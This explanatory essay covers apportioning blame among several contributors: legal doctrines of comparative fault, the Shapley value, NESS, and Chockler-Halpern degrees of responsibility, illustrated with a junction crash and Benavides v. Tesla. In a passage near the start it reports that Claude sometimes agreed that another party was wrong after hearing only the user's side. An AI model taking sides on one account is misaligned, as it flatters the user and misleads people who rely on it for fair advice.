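# How AI systems should assign blame when many contributors share causal responsibility

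## What it means to share the blame for an outcome

Apportioning blame means deciding how responsible each party is for an outcome that several parties caused together. Courts do it when they divide the cost of an accident, and managers do it after a failed project. People now ask AI systems to do it too, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The task is hard for anyone, because several acts can cause one outcome and the established rules for weighing them conflict.

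Road accidents are the clearest example. Tamura and Shin (2026), in *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a model to estimate from dashboard camera frames how to divide 100% of the responsibility between the driver and the other party. A pedestrian might get 60% and the driver 40%. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficRAG*, built a system that turns crash video into a written description, looks up the relevant Chinese traffic law and similar past cases, and drafts a liability report with a ratio of fault. One of their examples is a car door that opens into a vehicle approaching from behind. Both teams present their systems as aids to human investigators and warn against using them to decide cases.

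Harassment can raise the problem on a larger scale, because hundreds of accounts may target one victim without any of them doing much alone. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had started testing tools based on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a Financial Times report that such models had already replaced half of the company's requests for human review.

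Disputes over credit are much like disputes over blame. For example, two people write a paper together, and one of them asks a chatbot whose name should come first. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of sampled conversations with Claude, the company's model, were requests for personal advice, and about a quarter of those concerned work and careers. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account.

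AI systems can also be the ones blamed. Developers now set several language-model agents to work on one task, with one searching the web, say, and another writing code. When the team fails, the developers want to find out which agent or step caused the failure, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) points out that most earlier test collections assumed a single step caused each failure. Kim and colleagues asked three experts to mark the faulty steps in 289 logs, without telling them what a correct strategy would look like, and the experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first and fault them for starting with code, while another finds that order reasonable.

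### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

Some of the disagreement arises because "Whose fault was it?" can be a question about what caused the outcome, who must answer for it, who deserves criticism or who should pay. Tamura and Shin acknowledge that their labels do not account for the law of any particular place, which limits how well the labels distinguish causal contribution from legal responsibility.

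Responsibility is the relation between an agent and an outcome that can make the agent answerable for it. It requires more than causing the outcome. The agent must also have had some control over what happened and some chance of foreseeing it. For example, a waiter reading a message on his phone as he crosses a restaurant trips over a bag that a guest put exactly where the host told her to, and he spills a bowl of soup on another diner's laptop. The cook who filled the bowl is a cause of the damage in the limited sense that the laptop would still work without the soup, but hardly anyone would call the cook responsible.

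The guest is a harder case. She chose to put the bag down and could have seen that someone might trip on it, so it is fair to ask her for an explanation. She has a good one, because the host told her to leave it there. Blame is moral criticism of an agent for an outcome, and an excuse or a justification reduces it. The waiter has neither, so he is to blame. But the restaurant's owner, who was at home asleep, may well have to pay for the laptop. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a loss, and the law sometimes places it on a person who did nothing wrong and contributed nothing to the accident. A model that names the owner has therefore identified who should pay, but not who is to blame.

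Employers are ordinarily in the same position as the owner. As the legal philosopher John Gardner's *Causation in the Law* explains, the law holds employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, whether or not the employer helped to cause them. The employee may also be liable. Lawyers say that the employer bears the risk of the employee's conduct, and people can bear the same kind of risk for an animal or machine they own or control. A person can even be liable when nothing has gone wrong, as with income tax, though a fine for evading that tax does presuppose a wrong.

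Courts first ask whether the defendant's conduct contributed causally to the harm. They then ask, under the heading of "proximate cause", whether that contribution was of a kind that matters for legal responsibility. Lawyers disagree about whether this second question is about causes or policy. Gardner is wary of the contrast, arguing that tying responsibility to causal contribution is itself one of the law's policies.

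Blame depends on what an agent knew or should have known, so an agent can cause an outcome without being to blame for it, or share the blame without having caused it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) gives the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but blame may be out of place if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A court would probably care less about what the doctor knew than about what a doctor ought to know. Halpern's other example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. Only the marksman with live bullets caused the prisoner's death, but all ten were equally ignorant. Halpern's measure of blame averages over the possibilities open to each marksman, and so assigns each of them 1/10.

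### How causes combine

The separation of these four ideas still leaves the problem of several people who each contributed, and the way in which their contributions combined makes a difference. Halpern sets out the two basic patterns with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a match and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, then

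F = min(L, M),

and when both occur the fire is a case of joint causation: neither event was enough alone. If the wood is dry and either will do, then

F = max(L, M),

and when both occur the fire is a case of overdetermination, in which it had more than one sufficient cause and the removal of either one would have changed nothing. The but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, finds two causes in the wet forest and none in the dry one, and this is why some lawyers prefer the NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

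Accidents commonly have joint causes. In the New York case of Hill v. Edmonds (1966), one driver left a truck in the middle of the road at night with its lights off, and another driver, who should have noticed it, ran into it. The crash would not have happened if either driver had been careful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a survey of Anglo-American tort and criminal law, reports that courts commonly hold each contributor in such a case liable for the whole harm. They do the same when two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm alone, so neither can avoid liability by blaming the other. They also impose liability in cases that combine these patterns, where any two of three contributors would have been enough to cause the harm.

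Timing can change who is liable. If two hunters' bullets strike a man at the same moment and either alone would have killed him, both hunters are liable for his death. If the first bullet kills him before the second arrives, only the first hunter is liable, although the second behaved just as badly.

Contributions can also form a chain in which one act prompts another. If A pays B to kill someone, the law calls B the principal and A the accomplice, even if A gave the orders and is more culpable. In other chains, the later act frees the earlier person from liability altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists demanding conditions for this. The later actor must have acted voluntarily, free of threats and with serious fault, which usually means intention and sometimes recklessness, but not carelessness. The later actor must also have had a motive that the earlier person did not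 supply. Someone who gives another person a reason to do harm therefore cannot easily use that person's choice as a defence.

Liability for an omission usually requires a duty to act. A stranger who watches a swimmer drown is usually not liable, but a parent of the swimmer is, as is anyone who had undertaken to help or had created the danger, provided that a rescue would have worked. Even where there was a duty to act, the law is more lenient with omissions. Gardner describes two contractors who independently fail to deliver essential building supplies on time, so that the work would have stalled even if one of them had delivered. He compares them to the two hunters and treats "nobody caused it" as false in both cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts agree about the hunters but hold no one liable in most cases of overdetermined omission. Liability can therefore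 depend on how the conduct is described. The driver in Hill v. Edmonds left an unlit truck in the road, which is an act, and failed to light it, which is an omission.

Finally, some outcomes have so many contributors that no single one seems to matter. Halpern compares an election won by 11 votes to 0 with one won by 6 to 5. Under his definition, each vote for the winner is a cause of the victory in both elections, but he holds each voter less responsible in the 11–0 election, where changing one vote would not have changed the result. Mass harassment can have this structure. Meta's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) announced that the company would remove coordinated campaigns that use multiple accounts to target individuals. Participants in such a campaign can at least be blamed for their common plan. Strangers who each post one unkind remark have no such plan,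 but their target may suffer just as much.

### The junction case

A hypothetical accident combines several of these patterns. A courier is speeding towards a junction at night, where someone has illegally parked a van that blocks the view. The courier hits a cyclist who is riding without lights. The cyclist's loss comes to $100,000. The company the courier works for sets delivery schedules that no one can meet at legal speeds.

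The collision happens if the courier is speeding and cannot see the cyclist in time. Either the van or the missing lights is enough to hide the cyclist. All three faults were present that night, and the table shows the result of changing them.

| Change to the facts | Can the courier see the cyclist in time? | Does the collision happen? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| The courier keeps to the speed limit | No | No |
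| The van is not there | No, because the cyclist has no lights | Yes |
| The cyclist has lights | No, because the van blocks the view | Yes |
| The van is not there and the cyclist has lights | Yes | No |

In Halpern's notation, the collision is C = min(S, max(V, U)), where S is the speeding, V is the van and U is the unlit bicycle. The speeding and the hiding of the cyclist are joint causes of the collision. The van and the missing lights overdetermine the hiding, since either would have been enough to hide the cyclist. The employer contributed indirectly, by influencing the courier's decision to speed. The cyclist is both the victim and a contributor.

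There are five main positions on how to assign blame in a case like this:

- Blame for an outcome is a fixed total, and the task is to divide it among the parties in percentages that sum to 100.
- Each party's blame should follow the effect of that party's act on the outcome, as a formal theory of causation measures it.
- Each party should answer separately for its own part, so that one party's blame does not shrink merely because others are also to blame.
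- The seriousness of each party's fault, including what that party intended, knew and had a duty to do, should come before the size of its causal contribution.
- Blame should reach the organisation or the system that shaped the individual acts, such as the company that set the courier's schedule.

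## Dividing a fixed total into percentage shares

Percentages that sum to 100 are the most familiar way to assign fault. Juries use them in verdicts, insurers use them to settle claims, and Tamura and Shin's model uses them to divide fault for a crash between the driver and the other party.

The argument for a fixed total is that there is only one loss to divide. The cyclist at the junction is $100,000 worse off and must bear whatever the courier and the van owner do not pay. A fixed total makes it clear that lowering one party's share raises another's. It prevents the cyclist from collecting the full sum from each defendant, and a defendant who blames someone else can shift part of the loss but cannot reduce it. Shares also make disputes more specific, because a van owner who objects to 40% has to propose another figure and say who should take the difference.

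Most liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, is all or nothing. Kaiserman (2017) argues in *Partial Liability* that defendants should instead be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss, because tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they cause. This argument is about dividing a sum of money, and it extends to blame only if blame is also a fixed quantity, which many philosophers deny.

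### How courts set the percentages

Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which goes back to the English case of Butterfield v. Forrester (1809), a claimant whose own carelessness contributed even slightly to the harm recovered nothing. Votruba (2020), in *Dividing Responsibility*, reports that thirty-seven American states adopted an alternative between 1969 and 1984. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia kept the old rule, so the cyclist would probably get nothing there. Critics also suspected that jurors who found the rule too harsh were tempted to decide that a careless claimant had been careful.

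The alternative is comparative fault, which reduces the claimant's award by the claimant's own percentage. The American Law Institute devoted a volume of its influential *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* to apportionment because nearly every state had adopted some version of comparative liability. Section 8 gives two kinds of factor for setting the percentages. One is the nature of each person's conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intent to do harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. The section contains no formula for combining them. A jury might think that the courier, who chose to speed, behaved worse than the cyclist, who may have forgotten the lights, but have no guidance on whether that difference is worth ten percentage points or forty.

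Votruba tested how much people's percentage shares differ. She gave 210 American adults a short story in which a driver called Rick, speeding on a wet and foggy road, hits a bus that has run out of fuel and is partly blocking the way. They divided 100% among Rick's driving, the conditions, the bus, luck and anything else. Those who considered Rick negligent, about four in five, gave his driving 63% on average. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and tended to be multiples of ten.

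These people gave about 18% to the weather and luck, neither of which can pay damages. A court divides responsibility only among people and organisations, so it would have to reassign that 18%, raising the parties' percentages although nobody thought worse of their conduct. A jury's division is also hard to contest. Votruba quotes the Supreme Court of Minnesota, which refuses to replace a jury's division with its own unless the evidence clearly fails to support the jury's. The spread in her study comes from individuals who answered alone, and the results may well vary less between juries of twelve who deliberate together.

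### Thresholds

Comparative fault has a pure form, in which the claimant always recovers damages minus their own percentage of fault, and a modified form, in which a claimant with too large a share recovers nothing. Most states with the modified form use the "50% rule", which bars recovery when the claimant's share is above 50%. Others use the "49% rule", which also bars recovery at exactly 50%. The table applies each rule to the cyclist's $100,000.

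| Cyclist's share of fault | Pure | 50% rule | 49% rule | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99,000 | $99,000 | $99,000 | $0 |
| 49% | $51,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 51% | $49,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In 2019 Votruba counted twelve states with the pure form, twenty-three with the 50% rule and ten with the 49% rule. Florida dropped the pure form for most negligence claims in 2023. Louisiana followed in January 2026, when the Louisiana Legislature's *HB431* (2025) took effect. It bars recovery by plaintiffs who are at least 51% at fault and requires judges to tell jurors about that rule's effect.

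Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, gives both sides of the argument in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). Supporters of a threshold say that beyond some point people are responsible for their own harm. Opponents call it a knife-edge, since a claimant with 50.1% of the fault gets nothing while one with 49.9% may recover a large sum. Votruba's results strengthen the objection, because about 16% of the participants who found Rick negligent gave him exactly 50%, the figure at which the two modified rules differ. A threshold also departs from the reasoning that makes percentages attractive, because at 51% the cyclist bears the entire loss even though the jury has found the others responsible for 49% of it.

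States also differ in how they compare the claimant's share of fault with the defendants'. Most add the defendants' shares together, but a few, such as Wisconsin, compare the claimant with each defendant separately. If a Wisconsin jury assigned 50% of the fault to the courier, 30% to the cyclist and 20% to the van owner, the cyclist could recover from the courier but not from the van owner.

### When one party cannot pay

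Percentage shares determine what each party should pay, but the victim may not be able to collect it. Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the blame for a $100,000 loss to the courier, 20% to the van owner and 20% to the cyclist, and neither the courier nor his employer has any money. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the cyclist collects $20,000 from the van owner and loses the courier's $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole award from any liable party, so the cyclist can collect $80,000 from the van owner. The van owner then has a $60,000 claim against the courier, which is worthless because the courier has no money.

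French law has a similar rule. The economist Bruno Deffains, introducing Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), explains that the rule is meant to protect the victim from the risk that one of the wrongdoers is insolvent. Several liability fits Kaiserman's principle better, since no defendant pays for more than its own contribution. But if a defendant can't pay, the victim bears the loss, despite often having done nothing wrong. Votruba notes that American states have nonetheless been moving towards several liability.

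### A driver and a carmaker

A Florida case shows how percentage shares work when one of the parties made a partly automated car. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

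In August 2025 a Miami jury in Benavides v. Tesla found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned the remaining 67% to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages against Tesla as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Those sums are 33% of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and so are not divided by share of responsibility. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the total loss, although the jury found it responsible for only a third.

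The plaintiffs argued that the car should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla reply that McGee overrode the safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee's recklessness alone does not defeat the verdict, because the jury already assigned him two thirds of the responsibility. The groups need the stronger claim that the car was not defective, in which case Tesla's share should be zero.

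Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

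### Unknown sources and very many contributors

The jury in Miami knew what each party had done, but in Summers v. Tice (1948) nobody could tell which defendant had caused the injury. Two hunters carelessly fired shotguns in the direction of a third, and a pellet from one of the guns struck him in the eye. The Supreme Court of California required each shooter to prove that he had not fired that pellet and, when neither could, held both liable for the whole injury.

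The same court faced a larger version of the problem in Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980). Many companies had sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, and some of the daughters of women who took it developed cancer decades later. The daughters could seldom find out which company had made their mothers' pills. If a plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, the court allowed her to recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share, unless the company could show that it had not made the pills her mother took.

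Deffains points out that when one of two defendants caused a loss of 100, charging each of them 50 makes the innocent one pay 50 too much and the guilty one 50 too little. Dividing the loss by market share does not correct this in any single lawsuit, but the errors roughly cancel over many lawsuits. A company that sold a fifth of the pills pays a fifth of each award, and so ends up paying for about a fifth of the injuries. Deffains doubts that this gives companies the right incentive to prevent harm, but it does give the court a number that has some connection to what each company did.

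In Paroline v. United States (2014), no figure measured each offender's share of the harm. A man had abused his young niece and distributed photographs of the abuse, which thousands of people later obtained. Doyle Paroline had two of the images. Under a federal restitution law, the victim sought her full losses from him, nearly $3.4 million. The Supreme Court rejected that demand, but it also refused to excuse him on the ground that his individual effect was impossible to detect. It told trial courts to order a reasonable amount that reflected the offender's relative role, based on factors such as the number of other offenders and whether he had passed the images on. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that the statute gave judges no way to work out such an amount. Justice Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for all of the victim's losses.

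Congress responded in 2018 by requiring courts to order each such offender to pay at least $3,000, up to the total of the victim's losses. Victims may instead choose a single payment of $35,000 from a public fund. The minimum keeps an offender's payment from shrinking towards zero as the number of offenders grows, but it gives up proportionality for the smallest contributors, whose share of the harm nobody can measure anyway.

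Emissions are easier to count. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015 over the danger that a swollen glacial lake would flood his home. He asked RWE to pay 0.47% of the cost of protection, matching an estimate of its share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. The figure later fell to 0.38%. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in Lliuya v. RWE because the expert evidence indicated only about a 1% chance of a flood reaching the house within thirty years. But the judges accepted that German property law could, in principle, oblige a large emitter to pay in proportion to its emissions. Such a claim can proceed without the other emitters in court, as long as there is a reliable figure for total emissions.

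### The Shapley value

Market share and emissions work as measures of contribution because one pill or tonne is much like another, but speeding, bad parking and missing lights have no common unit. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, doesn't need one. It assigns each contributor the average difference that contributor makes to the total, across all the orders in which contributors could be added.

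*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the value to a case with the same structure as the junction. Three firms pour chemicals into a salmon pond, where anything above 75 units is lethal. One firm pours 50 units and the others 30 each, so the fish die only if the first firm and at least one of the others pollute. Likewise, the collision requires the courier's speeding and either the van or the missing lights. The three faults can be added in six orders, and in each order exactly one of them completes the conditions for the collision.

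| Order in which the faults are added | Fault that completes the collision |
|---|---|
| Courier, van owner, cyclist | Van owner |
| Courier, cyclist, van owner | Cyclist |
| Van owner, courier, cyclist | Courier |
| Van owner, cyclist, courier | Courier |
| Cyclist, courier, van owner | Courier |
| Cyclist, van owner, courier | Courier |

The courier completes it in four of the six orders and each of the other two contributors completes it in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The orders are a way to test each fault against every combination of the others, and do not describe the sequence of events that night.

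The general formula reaches the same result without listing the orders. Let v(G) be the harm that a group G of contributors would have caused without the rest, g the number of contributors in the group and n the number in the whole case. The share of contributor i is

φ(i) = Σ [(g − 1)! (n − g)! / n!] × [v(G) − v(G without i)],

where the sum covers every group that includes i. If the collision counts as 1, the courier makes a difference of 1 to the pair with the van owner, the pair with the cyclist and the group of all three. A pair has a weight of 1/6 and the full group a weight of 1/3, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. The van owner makes a difference only to the pair with the courier and gets 1/6, as does the cyclist.

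The but-for test considers only the full group, so it gives a very different answer. At the junction, only the speeding passes the test, so the courier would owe everything. Ferey and Dehez think such a division could hardly be fair. Equal division errs in the other direction by ignoring that the collision could not have happened without the courier, but it is still a common fallback. The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code by legal scholars, presume equal shares among likely contributors when none of them caused all of the damage or any identifiable part of it.

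| Method | Courier | Van owner | Cyclist | Cyclist recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | $100,000 |
| Shapley value | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | $83,333 |
| Equal thirds | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | $66,667 |

The cyclist's behaviour is the same in every row, and the choice of method alone moves the award by a third of the loss.

### What the axioms guarantee

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four properties, or axioms, each of which has a plausible legal meaning. The shares add up to the whole loss, so the victim receives exactly that amount. A party whose conduct made no difference to any group pays nothing. Two parties who make the same difference to every group pay the same. If a case consists of separate harms, dividing each one and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the total, so the cyclist could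 not change what anyone owes by suing for the bicycle and the broken leg separately. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) makes a similar argument for companies in a price-fixing cartel, and adds that a company's share should not depend on the currency or the units of measurement.

Anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the shares. But the requirement of equal treatment contains a judgment about what makes two parties equal, as the economist Peyton Young warned in a passage that Ferey and Dehez quote. The van owner and the cyclist get 1/6 each because their faults had the same effect. The formula doesn't account for whether either of them knew the danger, or for the difference between endangering strangers, as the van owner did, and mainly endangering oneself, as the cyclist did. The shares would be the same even if the van owner had parked there to cause a crash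 deliberately.

Ferey and Dehez's remedy is to give the parties weights that reflect their fault. They find this method in Webb v. Barclays Bank, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 2001. Mrs Webb, who had a weak leg after childhood polio, fell on her employer's badly kept forecourt, and a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court attributed £53,945 of the loss to the fall and £112,008 to the amputation. The bank had to pay all of the first sum. It also had to pay 25% of the second, because without the fall she would never have been in the doctors' care. The trust had to pay the other 75%. The bank's total was £81,947. With equal weights it would have been £109,949.

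The Restatement recommends the same procedure: divide the damage by cause as far as possible, then divide each remaining part by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez show that for successive injuries this amounts to a weighted Shapley value, and that every division within certain limits corresponds to some set of weights. The formula would therefore have fitted a division of 40% and 60% as well as it fits the court's 25% and 75%, so the fit is no reason to think the court's division correct.

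Under those limits, no group of parties may pay less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm it added to what the others would have caused. At the junction, neither the van owner nor the cyclist added any harm by that measure, so the courier is left with the whole loss. Ferey and Dehez reject this same outcome in the pond case. The principle that nobody should pay for more than the harm they added must therefore be set aside when causes overdetermine part of the outcome, even though it sounds obvious for successive injuries.

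Someone must also decide whom to count. Ferey and Dehez start from a world in which nobody acted wrongfully, so a judge, or an AI system in the judge's place, must list the wrongful acts before applying the formula. The list for the junction has three entries and leaves out the courier's employer. Changes to the list can matter more than the arithmetic. If a second van had been parked illegally beside the first, and either alone would have blocked the view, there would be four contributors and twenty-four orders. The courier's share would rise from 2/3 to 3/4 and the cyclist's would fall from 1/6 to 1/12, although neither had done anything differently.

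## Blaming by effect on the outcome

The Shapley value divides a fixed total according to the difference each party made. On a simpler view, people deserve blame for an outcome to the extent that their acts affected it, and the percentages for several people may add up to more or less than 100%. This view is appealing partly because the effect of an act doesn't depend on anyone's sympathies. Whether the collision at the junction would have happened without the van depends on speed, sight lines and lamps. A computer can sometimes check the answer by rerunning a simulated event with one act changed.

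### Tests for a cause

The but-for test is the simplest way to assess an act's effect on the outcome. Robertson (2009) cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who acknowledged the test's "virtual universality" in 1975. The test gives sensible results for most accidents, including those with joint causes, because every act that was necessary for the outcome passes.

California's highest court said in In re M.S. (1995) that the but-for test works well in most situations, but that courts should not use it when either of two causes could have produced the result alone, which is called overdetermination. In Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Railway (1927), for example, sparks from a locomotive started a fire, which merged with another fire and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire would have been enough, so the railway could truthfully say that the property would have burned anyway. The Supreme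 Court of Wisconsin still held the railway liable for the whole loss.

The Wisconsin judges were willing to accept a different result if lightning had started the second fire. The railway's sparks would have had the same effect either way, so the judges evidently cared about something besides effects.

Many American courts began to ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Both fires meet this test. But the test doesn't define "substantial", and courts have used it to decide both whether an act caused the harm and whether the connection was close enough to justify liability. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) defends the older but-for test and quotes the torts scholar Dan Dobbs's remark that the newer one is "not so much a test as an incantation". A jury in the junction case could call the missing lights substantial or insubstantial,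 and nobody could show that it was wrong.

The NESS test is more precise. Wright (1985) proposed it in *Causation in Tort Law*, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré and the philosopher J.L. Mackie. Under the test, an act was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. The set doesn't have to include everything that happened, so in the case of the two fires, the railway's fire counts as a cause because it is necessary to a set that leaves out the other fire.

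The test also covers cases in which nobody's act was either necessary or sufficient. Suppose that five units of a chemical will poison a stream and seven firms each release one unit. No firm could have saved the stream by holding back or poisoned it alone. But any five of the releases form a sufficient set, and each release is necessary to the sets of five that contain it, so all seven firms are causes. At the junction, speeding and the van form one sufficient set, and speeding and the missing lights form another, so all three faults pass the test.

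Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, call Wright's work the most successful and influential in the area, but they question what "sufficient" means. Suppose a man swallows enough poison to guarantee that he will be dead by morning, but a gunman kills him before the poison does. The poison was sufficient for his being dead by morning, yet it did not cause his death. Wright can exclude the poisoner by requiring that the causal process actually ran to completion, but then the test depends on the idea of causing that it was supposed to explain. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, a message to an online discussion group for lawyers, makes the related practical point that one has to decide whether two causes overlapped or one cut the other off before applying the test. That is easy at the junction, where the van and the missing lights hid the cyclist at the same moment,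 but it can be much harder when two people failed to act.

The philosopher Michael Moore rejects explaining particular causes through general laws. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, replies that Moore relies too heavily on his own intuitions. Wright's view seems to be prevailing, at least among lawyers. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test, and so do a growing number of the courts that know about it.

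The NESS test gives only a yes or a no, which is the larger problem for someone who wants blame to follow effects. It classifies the courier, the van owner and the cyclist as causes of the collision without ranking them. Wright doesn't regard this as a defect, because he treats causation, legal responsibility and liability as separate questions.

### The degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, supply a number. Their degree of responsibility is

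1/(k + 1),

where k measures how far the act was from being decisive. The calculation has three cases:

1. If the outcome would not have happened without the act, k is 0 and the degree is 1.
2. If it would have happened anyway, look for other facts to change so that the outcome still occurs but now depends on the act. The smallest number of changes that achieves this is k.
3. If no changes achieve it, the act was not a cause and its degree is 0.

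In the 11–0 election, each voter's choice would have decided the result if five of the other ten had voted for the opponent, making it 6–5. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each of the six people who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. If 1,001 people had voted unanimously, each would have a degree of 1/501.

At the junction, the collision would not have happened if the courier had kept to the speed limit, so the courier's degree is 1. The van was not decisive, because the cyclist had no lights. If the cyclist had had lights, the collision would still have happened, but it would have depended on the van. Making the van decisive takes one change, so the van owner's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, the cyclist's degree is also 1/2.

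| Contributor | Passes but-for test | Passes NESS test | Degree of responsibility | Degree rescaled to 100% | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Yes | Yes | 1 | 50% | 66.7% |
| Van owner | No | Yes | 1/2 | 25% | 16.7% |
| Cyclist | No | Yes | 1/2 | 25% | 16.7% |

The degrees add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 turns them into percentages. The cyclist would then recover $75,000. The result differs from the Shapley value because the degree depends only on the nearest situation in which an act would be decisive, while the Shapley value depends on every combination of faults.

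Rescaling discards much of what the degrees express, though it is tempting for an AI system that has to output percentages. A voter in the 6–5 election has six times the responsibility of a voter in the 11–0 election. After rescaling, their shares are 1/6 and 1/11, a ratio of less than two. Du and Chen (2026) use these degrees in *Audita* to audit teams of AI agents and robots, and say explicitly that the degrees are not shares and need not sum to one.

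A weakness of the measure is that every necessary act scores 1, however small. *Graded causation and moral responsibility* (Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs, 2024) gives the example of a river in which ten units of chemicals will wipe out a species of fish. One company dumps nine units and another dumps one. Both acts were necessary, so both score 1, although the first company seems more responsible.

Chockler and Halpern noticed the difficulty and suggested giving each act a weight. An act's degree would be its own weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of whatever else has to change. Their example is a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person an unweighted degree of 1/2, but this looks like a slip. Removing either heap would have saved the porch, so both degrees should be 1. Weighting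 leaves them at 1, because nothing else has to change and each heap's weight is divided by itself. If either heap had been enough alone, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1. Weighting therefore works for overdetermination but not for the joint causes that prompted it.

The numbers also depend on what the model includes. If the model of the junction includes the delivery schedule, and the courier would have slowed down under a reasonable schedule, the employer also gets a degree of 1 and nobody else's number changes. Halpern accepts that one event can have several reasonable models and that an act may be a cause in one but not in another. He counts this as an advantage, because it turns a vague argument about causes into a specific one about which model fits the facts.

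### Allowing for what people knew

Chockler and Halpern reserve the word "blame" for a different number, which takes account of what the agent knew. List the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, work out the agent's degree of responsibility in each, and average them according to how likely the agent thought each one was:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it).

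For each of the ten marksmen in the firing squad, this comes to 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. The blame is split equally only because the marksmen are equally unsure who has the bullet. A marksman who is certain that he has blanks gets a degree of blame of 0 even if he fires the fatal shot, and one who is certain that he has the bullet gets 1 even if he fires a blank.

An unreasonable belief would thus be a complete excuse, unless a court uses the beliefs the agent should have had, as it might with the doctor. It can also use the beliefs a person would hold after the event, and different legal theories have favoured each of these. The choice makes a large difference at the junction. Suppose the van owner thought there was a 2% chance that a speeding vehicle would meet a cyclist there that night, and that 90% of cyclists use lights. The van would be decisive for a cyclist with lights and have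 a degree of 1/2 for one without, so the owner's blame is

0.02 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.019.

Someone who knows about the collision but not the missing lights would drop the 2% and get 0.95. Most careless acts do no harm, so the earlier figure will be close to zero for almost any careless person. It may still be useful for comparing people.

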